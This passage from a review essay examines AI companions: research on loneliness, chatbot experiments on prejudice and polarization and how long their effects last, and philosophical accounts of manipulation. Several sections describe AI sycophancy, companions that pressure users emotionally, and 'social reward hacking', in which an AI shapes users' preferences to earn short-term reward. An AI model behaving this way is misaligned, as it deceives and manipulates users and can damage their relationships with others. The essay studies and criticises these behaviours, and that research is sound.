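Following the same people over time helps show what came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so predicted more loneliness later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up by Zhang's team, links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. That matches the deactivation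 trial, but something else, such as a new job in a strange town, could still cause the loneliness, the chatting and the lack of contact.

Other trials have found benefits or been inconclusive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week experiment in which people became less lonely than a group that received nothing, and felt more connected to their university, though any pleasant daily activity might have had the same effect. A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared chatbots with different voices and conversation topics. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that both affected how emotionally dependent people became. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

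### What users say in favour

Many users say their companions help them. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. Many members had drifted into a relationship while using a chatbot for something practical. They wrote about feeling less lonely, having support at any hour and improving their mental health. Few reported harm, though some admitted to emotional dependence. The study covered the posts the community liked best, and the community describes itself as supportive of AI relationships, so unhappy users may have kept quiet or left.

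Some people find it easier to tell an AI companion about a painful past than to tell another person. A young adult interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) disliked telling other people about past hurt but didn't mind telling an AI partner. Interviewees also felt less guilty about burdening friends with their troubles. For someone leaving a bad relationship, confiding in an AI could be a first step towards talking to people again, but it could equally remove the need to. One interviewee described the AI as offering "something that no other human can provide me with".

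Companions may also be useful for practising social interactions. In a survey of teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 18% said they used companions this way. A shy boy could, for example, rehearse asking a classmate to the cinema. The survey did not test whether the practice made real conversations easier.

Some companions encourage users to talk to other people. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a woman told a chatbot called Lexa about conflicts with her mother and stepfather. Lexa affirmed her view but also helped her consider theirs, and encouraged her to talk to others. She followed the advice and wrote that it had helped her. But Lexa also upset her by suggesting that she see a therapist, which she could not afford, and the researchers counted hers among the 12 conversations with some harm.

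Users' own accounts cannot settle whether this is typical. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which also recruited companion users on Reddit, warns that such accounts cannot show whether an AI displaces human relationships. Users know how they feel about their companion, but not how much time they would have spent with friends without it.

### AI girlfriends and attitudes to women

Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, argue that AI romance apps wrong women even if no user ever treats a woman worse as a result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

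1. The app gives its user a partner who will never reject him and who exists to satisfy him. He can choose her name, appearance and personality, and delete her when he likes.
2. This fits four of the signs of objectification listed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum: treating someone as a tool, as interchangeable, as lacking autonomy and as something to own.
3. The chatbot plays the part of a woman in a society where men have long had power over women. The app as a whole therefore communicates that women are there for men to control.
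4. Communicating this is an injustice in itself, just as a racist poster wrongs the people it caricatures whether or not it persuades anyone.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is conscious, because the women it is meant to wrong are real ones.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. A racist poster expresses a claim about a whole group, but a man who designs one girlfriend on his phone may regard her as fiction and draw no conclusion about his colleagues. Holdier and Weirich reply that people can take part in objectifying others without realising it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the app expresses a claim about women in general.

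They also describe the users as mostly male. Of the people who donated conversations to Nguyen and colleagues, 40% were women, and some of these women had romantic or flirtatious chats with male characters. If a woman can design and delete an AI boyfriend just as easily, defenders of the argument must either accept that such apps demean men too or explain why AI girlfriends are different. Holdier and Weirich explain the difference by appealing to the existing inequality between men and women, so their conclusion rests at least as much on that inequality as on the design of the app.

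Whether AI girlfriends make men more sexist is a separate, empirical question, and Holdier and Weirich write, "We lack the empirical data to say." They also mention the opposite possibility, that an abusive man might use an app as a safe outlet for his wish to control someone. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that companions that put up with insults could let users practise treating people badly.

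A survey that found more sexism among men with AI girlfriends would not show that the apps caused it, because men who already resent women may prefer a partner who cannot refuse them. Guingrich and Graziano cite a related experiment in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing like a human or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. This suggests that humanlike machines can lower people's regard for other humans, but watching a robot dance is very different from having an AI girlfriend, and the experiment did not deal with attitudes towards women in particular.

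A better test would randomly assign men who want an AI girlfriend to one that agrees to everything or one that sometimes refuses, and measure their attitudes to women before and after several months. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the agreeable version made some of the men more hostile.

### A companion designed to improve relationships

None of these trials tested a companion app designed to change how users feel about other people. Guingrich and Graziano used Replika as its developer sells it, and Zhao and colleagues took AI away from participants. The planned three-day experiment with student avatars comes closer to that purpose but has no published results. The chatbots that reduced prejudice did so in single conversations with people who had no relationship with them.

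Knox and colleagues suggest that when a user mentions an evening out, such a companion could reply, "Enjoy your time with friends!" instead of sounding hurt. It could also ask the man who complains about his neighbours whether he has spoken to them since last week. To test this, researchers could randomly give users of an existing app either the ordinary version or one that encourages contact, and regularly ask them how they feel about particular people as well as groups. They could also question those people, since a user may feel warmer towards her sister without having called her.

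## How long the effects last and how well they are measured

Most experiments on chatbots and social attitudes consist of one conversation and a survey a few minutes later. Some researchers have surveyed participants again after a week or more. The table compares experiments with a single conversation and gives the percentage of participants who answered the later survey.

| Study and subject | Length | Comparison | Immediate effect | Follow-up | What remained |
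|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues, transgender rights | Six exchanges | No conversation | 3.9 points warmer | 1 week (43%) | 1.7 points, not significant |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, artificial Republican | 5 minutes | Chat about cats and dogs | 9.8 points warmer | 1 week (84%) | 1.0 point, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues, opponent who agrees | Up to four exchanges | Ally who agrees | Affective polarization 5.3 points lower | At least 4 weeks (82%) | No significant difference |
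| Rabb and colleagues, belief in antisemitic theories | One conversation | Chat about working from home | 13.1 points lower | 5 to 6 weeks (73%) | About half |
| The same experiment, feelings of people who viewed Jews unfavourably | One conversation | Chat about working from home | 7.3 points more favourable | 5 to 6 weeks | No significant difference between groups |
| Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, undocumented immigrants | One conversation | Chat about smartphones | Prejudice 0.12 standard deviations lower | 5 weeks | Prejudice 2.6 points lower (of 100) |
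| Walter, opinions on Ukraine | 6 minutes | Chat that affirmed people's views | 0.4 points closer to the midpoint (of 7) | About a month (70%) | Still significant |
| Hruschka and Appel, listening while disagreeing | One conversation | Chat about firefighters | 0.23 standard deviations warmer | None | Unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues, flattery about a quarrel | Eight rounds | Critical chatbot | Willingness to repair 0.49 points lower (of 7) | None | Unknown |

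Changes in beliefs and opinions lasted better than changes in warmth towards a group. This seems plausible, because someone who learns that most big media owners are not Jewish may still know it five weeks later, while a friendlier feeling after a polite chat has little to sustain it. The conversation about undocumented immigrants was an exception, as prejudice was still lower five weeks later. With so few studies, though, differences in topic or in the chatbots' instructions could also explain the pattern.

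### What earlier reviews found

Few studies of prejudice had long follow-ups even before chatbots arrived. In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 experiments and found that 76% tested "light touch" interventions, whose long-term effects are unclear. A ten-minute chat with a chatbot is about as light as any of these. Paluck and colleagues singled out some studies as landmarks for qualities such as sustained programmes and imaginative measurement, but these often found limited effects.

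*What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a 2019 review of 27 randomised contact experiments by Elizabeth Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, applied a stricter standard by including only studies that measured the outcome after a delay. The last two experiments in the table would not qualify. Most of the 27 involved children and students, according to Tufts University, so they provide little evidence about the adults who take part in most chatbot experiments.

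In *Can We Really Reduce Ethnic Prejudice Outside the Lab?*, Lemmer and Wagner pooled studies of contact programmes in schools, neighbourhoods and other real settings. Attitudes had improved shortly after the programmes ended (123 comparisons, 11,371 participants), and the improvement was still present at least a month later (25 comparisons, 1,650 participants). But the later comparisons averaged only 66 participants each, and organisers may have been keener to follow up programmes that seemed to have worked.

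The effects of these programmes may also last longer because participants can make friends whom they may still have a month later, whereas talking to a chatbot that plays a Republican doesn't give the user a Republican friend.

### Why warmth fades

Effects also fade when the treatment doesn't involve AI. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between American partisans, such as correcting misperceptions about the other party. The average improvement was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. About 75% of it disappeared after a week and nearly all of it after two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025).

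The three researchers then tried to strengthen the treatments. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments at once. In another, with over 5,000 people, they tested a repeat treatment as a "booster shot". Neither method made the effects significantly larger or longer-lasting. Westwood argues that politicians and media companies gain votes and viewers from outrage, so a change in one person is "up against a powerful, unending tide".

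Alternatively, some of the warmth may never have been a real change. People who have just had a civil conversation may answer generously for a few minutes. Kim and colleagues accept that their results fit either explanation, and treat their immediate estimates as upper limits on any lasting change. Researchers could distinguish between the two by asking people again the next morning. If most of the warmth had gone overnight, before people had seen much political news, outside pressure would be a poor explanation for the loss.

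Crabtree and colleagues suggest that people may think less deeply when they talk to a machine, which would make the effects fade sooner. But the effects of conversations between people can fade too. Santoro and Broockman report in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* that conversations about a perfect day sharply reduced affective polarization, but that the reduction was gone within three months. The effects of deep canvassing did last three months, so a human partner may help effects last but not be enough to ensure it.

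Santoro and Broockman describe their immediate effect as reversing about two decades of growing polarization. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* equates a rise of 4.3 points with reversing eight years of growing animosity. Such comparisons are misleading when the effect is brief, because national surveys measure how people feel on an ordinary day, while these experiments measured how they felt just after an unusual conversation.

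### Faded or just unseen?

A small follow-up can miss an effect that is still there. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the target of 80%. Suppose the true effect is 0.1, about the average that Lowe found in preregistered contact experiments:

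n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 per group

If 57% of participants drop out before the follow-up, the researchers have to start with 1,570 / 0.43 ≈ 3,650 per group.

Crabtree and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.1, and their first session was about large enough. A week later, however, they had only 627 people in the control group and 528 in the group that had talked to GPT-4o. Without adjustments for participants' earlier answers, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was then

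d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/627 + 1/528) ≈ 0.17

Adjusting for earlier answers makes the estimates more precise, but weighting the data to correct for dropouts loses some of that precision. The published standard errors measure the uncertainty that remains, so they give a more direct way to estimate the chance that the follow-up would have found a significant effect if none of it had faded. The last column below shows that chance.

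| Outcome | Immediate effect | Standard error after a week | Chance of detecting the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (points) | 3.9 | 1.43 | 78% |
| Attitudes to rights (standard deviations) | 0.088 | 0.055 | 36% |
| Intentions to act (standard deviations) | 0.231 | 0.064 | 95% |

The follow-up was a good test of whether the effect on intentions lasted, and that effect faded. It would have missed the effect on attitudes nearly two times in three, even if everyone had stayed as persuaded as they were on the first day. The remaining effect on warmth could be the estimated 1.7 points, but a study with this precision would detect an effect of that size only about 22% of the time.

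The experiment with the artificial Republican gives much stronger evidence that the effect fades. Of the 1,104 Democrats, 924 returned for the follow-up, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect ran from −0.4 to 2.5 points, and even the upper end is about a quarter of the original 9.8-point effect.

Most of the warmth had clearly gone after a week, but a little may have remained, depending on the statistical method. Many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, and averages work poorly when answers cluster at one end of a scale. The researchers therefore also compared participants' ranks, a method they had not planned in exactly that form. By ranks, about 21% of the effect remained, which was statistically significant. The remaining effect seemed concentrated among the most extreme partisans, but the planned test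 for a difference between extreme and moderate partisans was not significant.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Demand effects, in which participants give the responses they think researchers want, could inflate any of these immediate results. Kim and colleagues reduced the risk by giving all four groups the same task, a political conversation with a partisan chatbot. To produce the results by trying to please the researchers, participants would have had to guess that the researchers expected agreement from a chatbot on the opposing side to work better than agreement from one on their own side.

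They also cite evidence that people answer much the same way even after they learn an experiment's purpose, and that paying them to give the expected answer doesn't reliably work. Rabb and colleagues cite similar findings. These findings are reassuring about online surveys in general, but people can still feel pressure to stay consistent with what they have just told a persuasive chatbot. A later survey that looks unrelated, as in the Miami study and Kim and colleagues' study, helps reduce both this pressure and the risk that people give the answer they think is expected.

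If a chat on any subject made people more generous, that would inflate the results of a study whose control group had no conversation. This is probably a small problem, because Democrats rated Republicans almost identically after debating cats versus dogs with a chatbot (17.0 degrees) and after playing Space Invaders (17.1).

An active control condition can also change people's answers, as the agreeing ally and the critical chatbot may have done. A study that included both a neutral chatbot group and a group with no chatbot would show which group's answers had changed.

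### Warm answers and kind behaviour

Nearly all these results are self-reported. In the trial in which Americans gave up AI, the two groups' own estimates of their time on AI differed by 0.43 standard deviations at the follow-up. The difference was only 0.11 in the ChatGPT records that Zhao and colleagues had from 326 participants. Some people may have cut back on AI assistants other than ChatGPT, but others probably misjudged their own use. People are unlikely to be better at judging how patiently they treat others.

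A change in feeling may not extend to other attitudes measured in the same survey. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes a beer commercial in which pairs of strangers assemble a bar together, learn that they disagree about politics and then talk over a drink. In an earlier study, watching it reduced hostility to the other party by 0.53 standard deviations but hardly changed antidemocratic attitudes. Santoro and Broockman's conversations also had no clear effect on a broad range of attitudes about holding politicians to account, even immediately afterwards.

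Behaviour seems to change less than feelings do. Five minutes with a bot from the other party made people six percentage points more likely to choose a conversation with a real opponent, an effect size of about 0.16. In another experiment, a chat of the same length raised warmth by 0.46. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different topics and samples. Still, choosing to talk to a stranger for three minutes is better evidence of openness than rating warmth on a slider.

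A feeling thermometer for a group is also an indirect measure of how someone treats a person. A Democrat who rates "Republicans" may be thinking of the president and still get on well with a Republican neighbour. Questions about groups also wouldn't help researchers study a woman who complains to her AI companion about her sister. They would need to ask her about her sister, and preferably question the sister as well.

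### Would months with a companion add up?

A companion can return to a subject dozens of times, which might make up for the fading. Suppose that each conversation makes a user 5.4 points warmer towards a group and that a quarter of the gain is left a week later, as in the average depolarization study. If every new conversation adds another 5.4 points to whatever is left, the gain eventually levels off at

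5.4 / (1 − share left by the next conversation)

If the effects of repeated conversations add up, the gain from one conversation a week levels off at 5.4 / (1 − 0.25) = 7.2 points. With one a day, about 82% of the gain is left each time, so it levels off at 5.4 / (1 − 0.82) = 30 points. But if each conversation only restores what has faded since the last one, the gain never exceeds 5.4 points, however often the user talks. The result depends far more on whether the effects add up than on the size of the first effect.

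The failed booster treatments suggest that repetition mostly restores effects that have faded. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports slightly more encouraging results. The study gave 2,588 participants either one or three messages about climate change and followed them for up to ten weeks. Three messages had a more durable effect than one, but only in the short term. A short-term gain may be enough for an AI companion, because its user will probably return the next day.

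Companions also have advantages over a series of messages. If the man who complains about his neighbours has an awkward conversation with one of them, his companion can discuss it with him that evening, while he still remembers what was said. Users may also confide more over time. *Living with AI Companions* suggests that people who start using a chatbot for practical things can come to use it more personally.

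The effects may build up over long periods. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they had been using AI made no difference. Perhaps AI gradually becomes part of people's routines and replaces small requests to friends and colleagues. However, people chose when to open their accounts, and early users may differ in other ways.

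The influence also seems likely to wear off, because people get used to a companion and may stop noticing its suggestions. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, Replika users' stronger wish for company had gone by the end of the third week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after that trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. But people who choose a companion for themselves may be slower to tire of it.

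The direction of the influence probably matters too. A companion that defends a user's neighbours has to overcome whatever made him resent them, and he can tell it to drop the subject. A companion that shares his resentment faces neither obstacle. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, and they would presumably be most willing to return to it. Months with a companion might therefore deepen a grievance even if the same number of months could not remove one, though no experiment has compared the two.

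### A trial that could tell

To find out, researchers would need people who already use a companion several times a week, and a company willing to let them change its instructions. They could randomly assign these users to four groups:

- the companion as the company normally offers it
- the same companion, with instructions to ask about the other person's side and suggest getting in touch
- the same companion, with instructions to comfort the user without judging people who are absent
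- no companion, with payment for giving it up

The second version would need an exception for users who describe abuse, because contact could endanger them. All participants could give up the companion for the first day. Zhao and colleagues had their control group do this to make the two groups' tasks seem more alike and to keep dropout rates similar.

The trial should run for at least six months, with a short survey every month. Besides rating social groups, participants would rate two people they know, one they get on with and one they often quarrel with. Then a random half of each companion group would stop using the companion, and the researchers would survey everyone again one and three months later. This would show whether any effect lasts after people stop or depends on continued use.

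The two people would also answer questions each month, without knowing which version the participant had. Each could report how often the participant had been in touch, whether they had quarrelled and whether either had apologised. Their answers would be a useful check on the participant's own. But people who no longer speak to the participant may refuse to take part, so the trial would probably miss the worst relationships.

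Such a study would also have to be large. By the formula above, it would need about 390 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 between any two groups. If 40% dropped out, it would have to recruit about 650 per group, or 2,600 in all, roughly four times as many as Zhao and colleagues recruited. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require more than 10,000. Monthly measurements would reduce these numbers somewhat, but comparing people who stop with people who continue would divide the groups further.

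The monthly results would then show how the effect changes with repeated use. If the difference between two versions of the companion kept widening, their effects would be adding up. If it appeared in the first month and stayed level, later conversations would only be maintaining it. If it shrank, users would be getting used to the companion. A difference that persisted among people who had stopped using the companion would suggest that something outside the app had changed, for instance that the two sisters had started calling each other again.

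## When influence on social attitudes is manipulation

Suppose a company secretly instructed its AI companion to make users warmer towards their neighbours, and the man who complains about immigrants came to like his neighbours a little more. He might be glad of the change and still feel tricked if he found out how it had happened. Whether the company manipulated him depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

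Scholars agree more on what manipulation isn't than on what it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Most philosophers also distinguish it from coercion, which leaves a person only one reasonable option. Charm, flattery, guilt trips and nagging fall between the two. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, separates the question of which of these tactics are manipulation from the question of what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. This allows for the possibility that some manipulation is justified and some honest influence is wrong.

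### Influence that people don't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes them. Most people share some of these weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, but others are personal. For example, if a companion learned that the woman with the neglectful sister is most easily hurt late at night, it could wait until then to mention the sister.

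On this view, manipulation mainly harms autonomy, because it leads people to pursue goals they didn't choose or act for reasons that aren't really their own. Even helpful manipulation therefore does some harm. If someone secretly steers a man into eating better, he is healthier, but he can't explain why his habits changed.

Some manipulation isn't hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her emotionally, but who still ends up resenting the media and the left more. In another example, a father keeps telling his adult daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

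Susser and colleagues reply that such people have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They argue that once someone knows about an influence, it becomes one more thing to consider when making a decision. But Marianne does consider it and still feels the resentment. Warning labels on flattering chatbots don't seem to weaken their influence either. Klenk adds that if noticing a trick stopped it from being manipulation, victims would be partly to blame for not noticing, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

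Defining manipulation as hidden influence therefore seems too narrow. Secrecy is still a bad sign, because people can't refuse an influence they don't know about.

### Feelings that don't fit the situation

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that a manipulator leads someone astray. On this account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks it should be.

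One of Noggle's examples is close to what a companion can do. Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic, but Mary has to cancel. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry when only sadness is appropriate. He can do this without lying. A person who deliberately turned the woman's sadness about her sister into contempt would be manipulating her in the same way.

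Noggle doesn't object to emotional appeals as such. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating the listener. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could tell a true and moving story about an immigrant without manipulating the user.

On Noggle's account, a sincere racist who stirs up fear of immigrants isn't a manipulator, because he believes that the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this. He says that the racist's behaviour may be even worse than manipulation, but that the fault is racism, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not lying. Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer can't ignore whether the influencer's ideals are valid. The objection matters for companions because, if a company's staff sincerely believed that users should feel guilty about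 their politics, none of their use of guilt would count as manipulation on Noggle's account.

Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to explain as leading someone astray, since the target may see the situation clearly. Noggle's newer theory (2025) treats manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure makes people give in against their better judgement. A user who cancels dinner with a friend because his AI companion sulks would be giving in to pressure, even if he knows exactly what the companion is doing.

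### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes a definition that covers open as well as hidden manipulation. A person acts manipulatively if both of these are true:

- The person aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- The person disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the other has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan carefully but are indifferent to whether the target sees a good reason.

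This account fits sycophancy better than the other two. Klem and Peters came close to measuring such indifference when they found that chatbots told each person in the same quarrel that they were not at fault. If a chatbot would also have told the sister that she was right, its agreement gives the woman no reason to think that she herself is right.

The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. It includes parents who get a small child to do something without explaining why, and probably a job applicant who dresses up for an interview. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents' manipulation is often permissible. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually call something manipulation to express disapproval, which a neutral definition leaves out. Showing that an AI companion is manipulative in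 Klenk's sense therefore doesn't show that it does anything wrong.

### When nobody intends it

An AI companion may turn a woman against her sister without anyone at the company intending it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and the word "deliberately" seems to exclude such a case. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, concludes that manipulation is often the wrong charge against algorithms, because the standard accounts require an intention or attitude that may be absent.

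The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to respond. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that algorithms manipulate, use the word "manipulation" more loosely, or hold designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent manipulation. The last option seems the most useful for companions. Researchers have published many measurements of sycophancy, so a developer who trains a chatbot on users' approval has good reason to expect it to flatter them.

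Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four parts:

- **Incentives:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This doesn't require it to be conscious.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
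- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A flattering chatbot's incentive is users' approval. This doesn't prove that the chatbot plans anything, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Harm is also difficult to measure, because researchers would need to know how a user would have felt about her sister, for example, without the chatbot. People will also disagree about which changes are harmful, especially in politics.

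Carroll and colleagues don't count all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that chooses maths exercises for students is supposed to change what they believe, and people can ask to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person is aware of it but doesn't assent. Coercion seems the wrong word for Marianne's case, since she hasn't agreed to feel resentful but nobody is forcing her to read Twitter.

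Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking users what influence they want, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. The later answer isn't enough by itself, because the influence may have altered the person's standards. For example, a man whose companion has taught him to despise his neighbours may be grateful because he believes he now sees them accurately.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that long relationships make this problem worse. A user who grows attached to a companion may come to want different things, and may rate it generously because she wants to please it. Developers commonly assume that users' goals are fixed and that their feedback shows whether the AI is meeting them. "Socioaffective alignment" means designing AI to account for these changes in users' goals and feedback.

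Kirk and colleagues describe social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions for short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of users' long-term well-being. They suggest it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Sometimes, however, the appeal is deliberate. They quote the chief executive of Replika, who said of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

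Kirk and colleagues are mostly concerned with the user's own good: whether a companion should satisfy present wishes or future interests, how users can keep making their own choices, and how to balance AI with human company. A companion could address all three concerns fairly well while leaving a user cheerful, independent, surrounded by like-minded friends and contemptuous of immigrants. An account of influence on social attitudes must therefore also consider the immigrants.

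### The case for influencing users deliberately

The strongest argument for deliberate influence is that users' prejudices can harm other people. One participant in the transgender rights experiment, a former manager, said they would not hire a transgender person. Such an attitude harms applicants, who have no say in how the manager's companion talks about them. Many people would think less of a human friend who heard the remark and said nothing. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite vice is failing to offer help or advice, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. A companion that never challenged its user would fail in a similar way.

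A second argument is that no companion can be neutral. When the man complains about his neighbours, the companion can agree, ask a question or change the subject, and each reply may affect how he feels about them. Defenders of "nudges" similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well put fruit there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded underground train to argue that unavoidable influence doesn't make every method of influence acceptable. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The argument is good, but the comparison is weaker for a chatbot's default behavior, because Jones can stand still, whereas a developer who knows that a chatbot flatters people and doesn't change it has still made a choice. So the argument justifies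 choosing deliberately how a companion talks about other people, but not keeping that choice secret.

Supporters can also point to teachers and novelists, who change how people feel about others and are often praised for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama isn't wrong at all. But people who open a novel know they are reading fiction, and the author doesn't rewrite the next chapter to suit their weaknesses. Pupils have several teachers, and their parents can find out what the school teaches. A companion would need similar openness and competition to deserve the same trust.

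### Improving people by their own standards

One way to limit the influence is to let users supply the values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes that assistants could coach users in empathy and other virtues by acting in line with the users' "deeply-held values". This works well for the woman if she wants to get on better with her sister and asks for help.

Philosophers debating moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better, have discussed stronger proposals. *AI as IA* (2025) describes several. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen imagined an AI that would monitor people's bodies, minds and surroundings and warn them of possible biases. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers preferred one that would question people as Socrates did, to make them think more carefully. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an AI adviser better informed than any human moral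 expert.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "exhaustive" from "auxiliary" moral enhancement. With exhaustive enhancement, people let an AI make their moral decisions, and their own moral abilities may waste away. With auxiliary enhancement, users state their principles and the AI helps them live up to them. This avoids imposing anyone else's values, but it can hardly improve people whose principles are bad. If a user believes that people should keep to their own kind, his companion would help him avoid neighbours from other groups more consistently. The paper concludes that to improve people, an AI must expose them to sound moral reasoning.

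*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that AI should reveal users' moral blind spots instead of reflecting their judgements. It recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" as the default personality, with a switch to Socratic questioning when users explicitly ask to explore their values. For a companion, it seems better to make questioning the default and offer the role model only on request. A user who answers questions can still reach his own conclusion, whereas a role model expresses values that somebody else has chosen.

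Questions can also be leading, as when GPT-4 used them to move people towards a fixed conclusion in the experiment by Argyle and colleagues. A companion designed to help the man think for himself would have no target opinion, so nobody could measure its success by how far his opinion moved.

### The case against

Users' attachment to AI companions is a strong reason to hold companions to a higher standard than other chatbots. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that people accept advice more readily from those they feel close to. Noggle argues that genuine friendship requires both people to renounce manipulation. Strangers have made no such agreement, which may be why people expect tricks from advertisers but feel betrayed when a friend uses them. A company that markets a chatbot as a friend invites the trust people place in friends, whether or not the chatbot can be one.

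Scale is another reason. The canvassers in Miami reached a few hundred voters. Sharma and colleagues note that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, and one change to its instructions could affect most of them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses the fear of "hypersuasion", influence that is cheap, easy to deploy and irresistible. The experiments on social attitudes did not find irresistible influence, but even a small effect could matter if it moved so many people in the same direction, because it would not cancel out the way rival canvassers' efforts partly do. The company could also reverse the direction after a change of owner or government, and users might not notice.

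Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong to some degree, and that online platforms make this more likely. For instance, a companion that raised immigration every evening after the user had asked it to stop would be disrespectful, even if its statistics were accurate and it wasn't being manipulative.

The argument from authenticity goes further. Sharma and colleagues, who found Claude judging users' partners, argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. An AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own therefore risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned" it is. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about the forest, write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks,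 or pressure her into putting the economy first, which would override her own judgement even though she knew all the facts.

Sharma and colleagues count accurate beliefs as part of being in charge of one's life, so a chatbot that corrects a false theory about Jews can empower a user who didn't want to hear it. They also accept that people may sometimes choose to defer to others. But they object to an AI that decides for the man how much his neighbours' feelings should matter to him.

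But it is hard to say which values are his own. His resentment may have come from videos an algorithm recommended last winter, in which case a companion that leaves it alone preserves the effect of an earlier influence. His prejudice may also be authentic. The authenticity argument covers what he would lose if a companion changed his values, but not whether that loss outweighs the harm his prejudice does to others.

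How much autonomy people lose is also uncertain. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any claim that they have lost autonomy needs empirical evidence. The experiments on social attitudes provide little of this evidence because they mostly measured opinions and warmth. Researchers could also ask participants a month later why they hold their new view and whether they can state the best argument against it.

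### The same questions for each case

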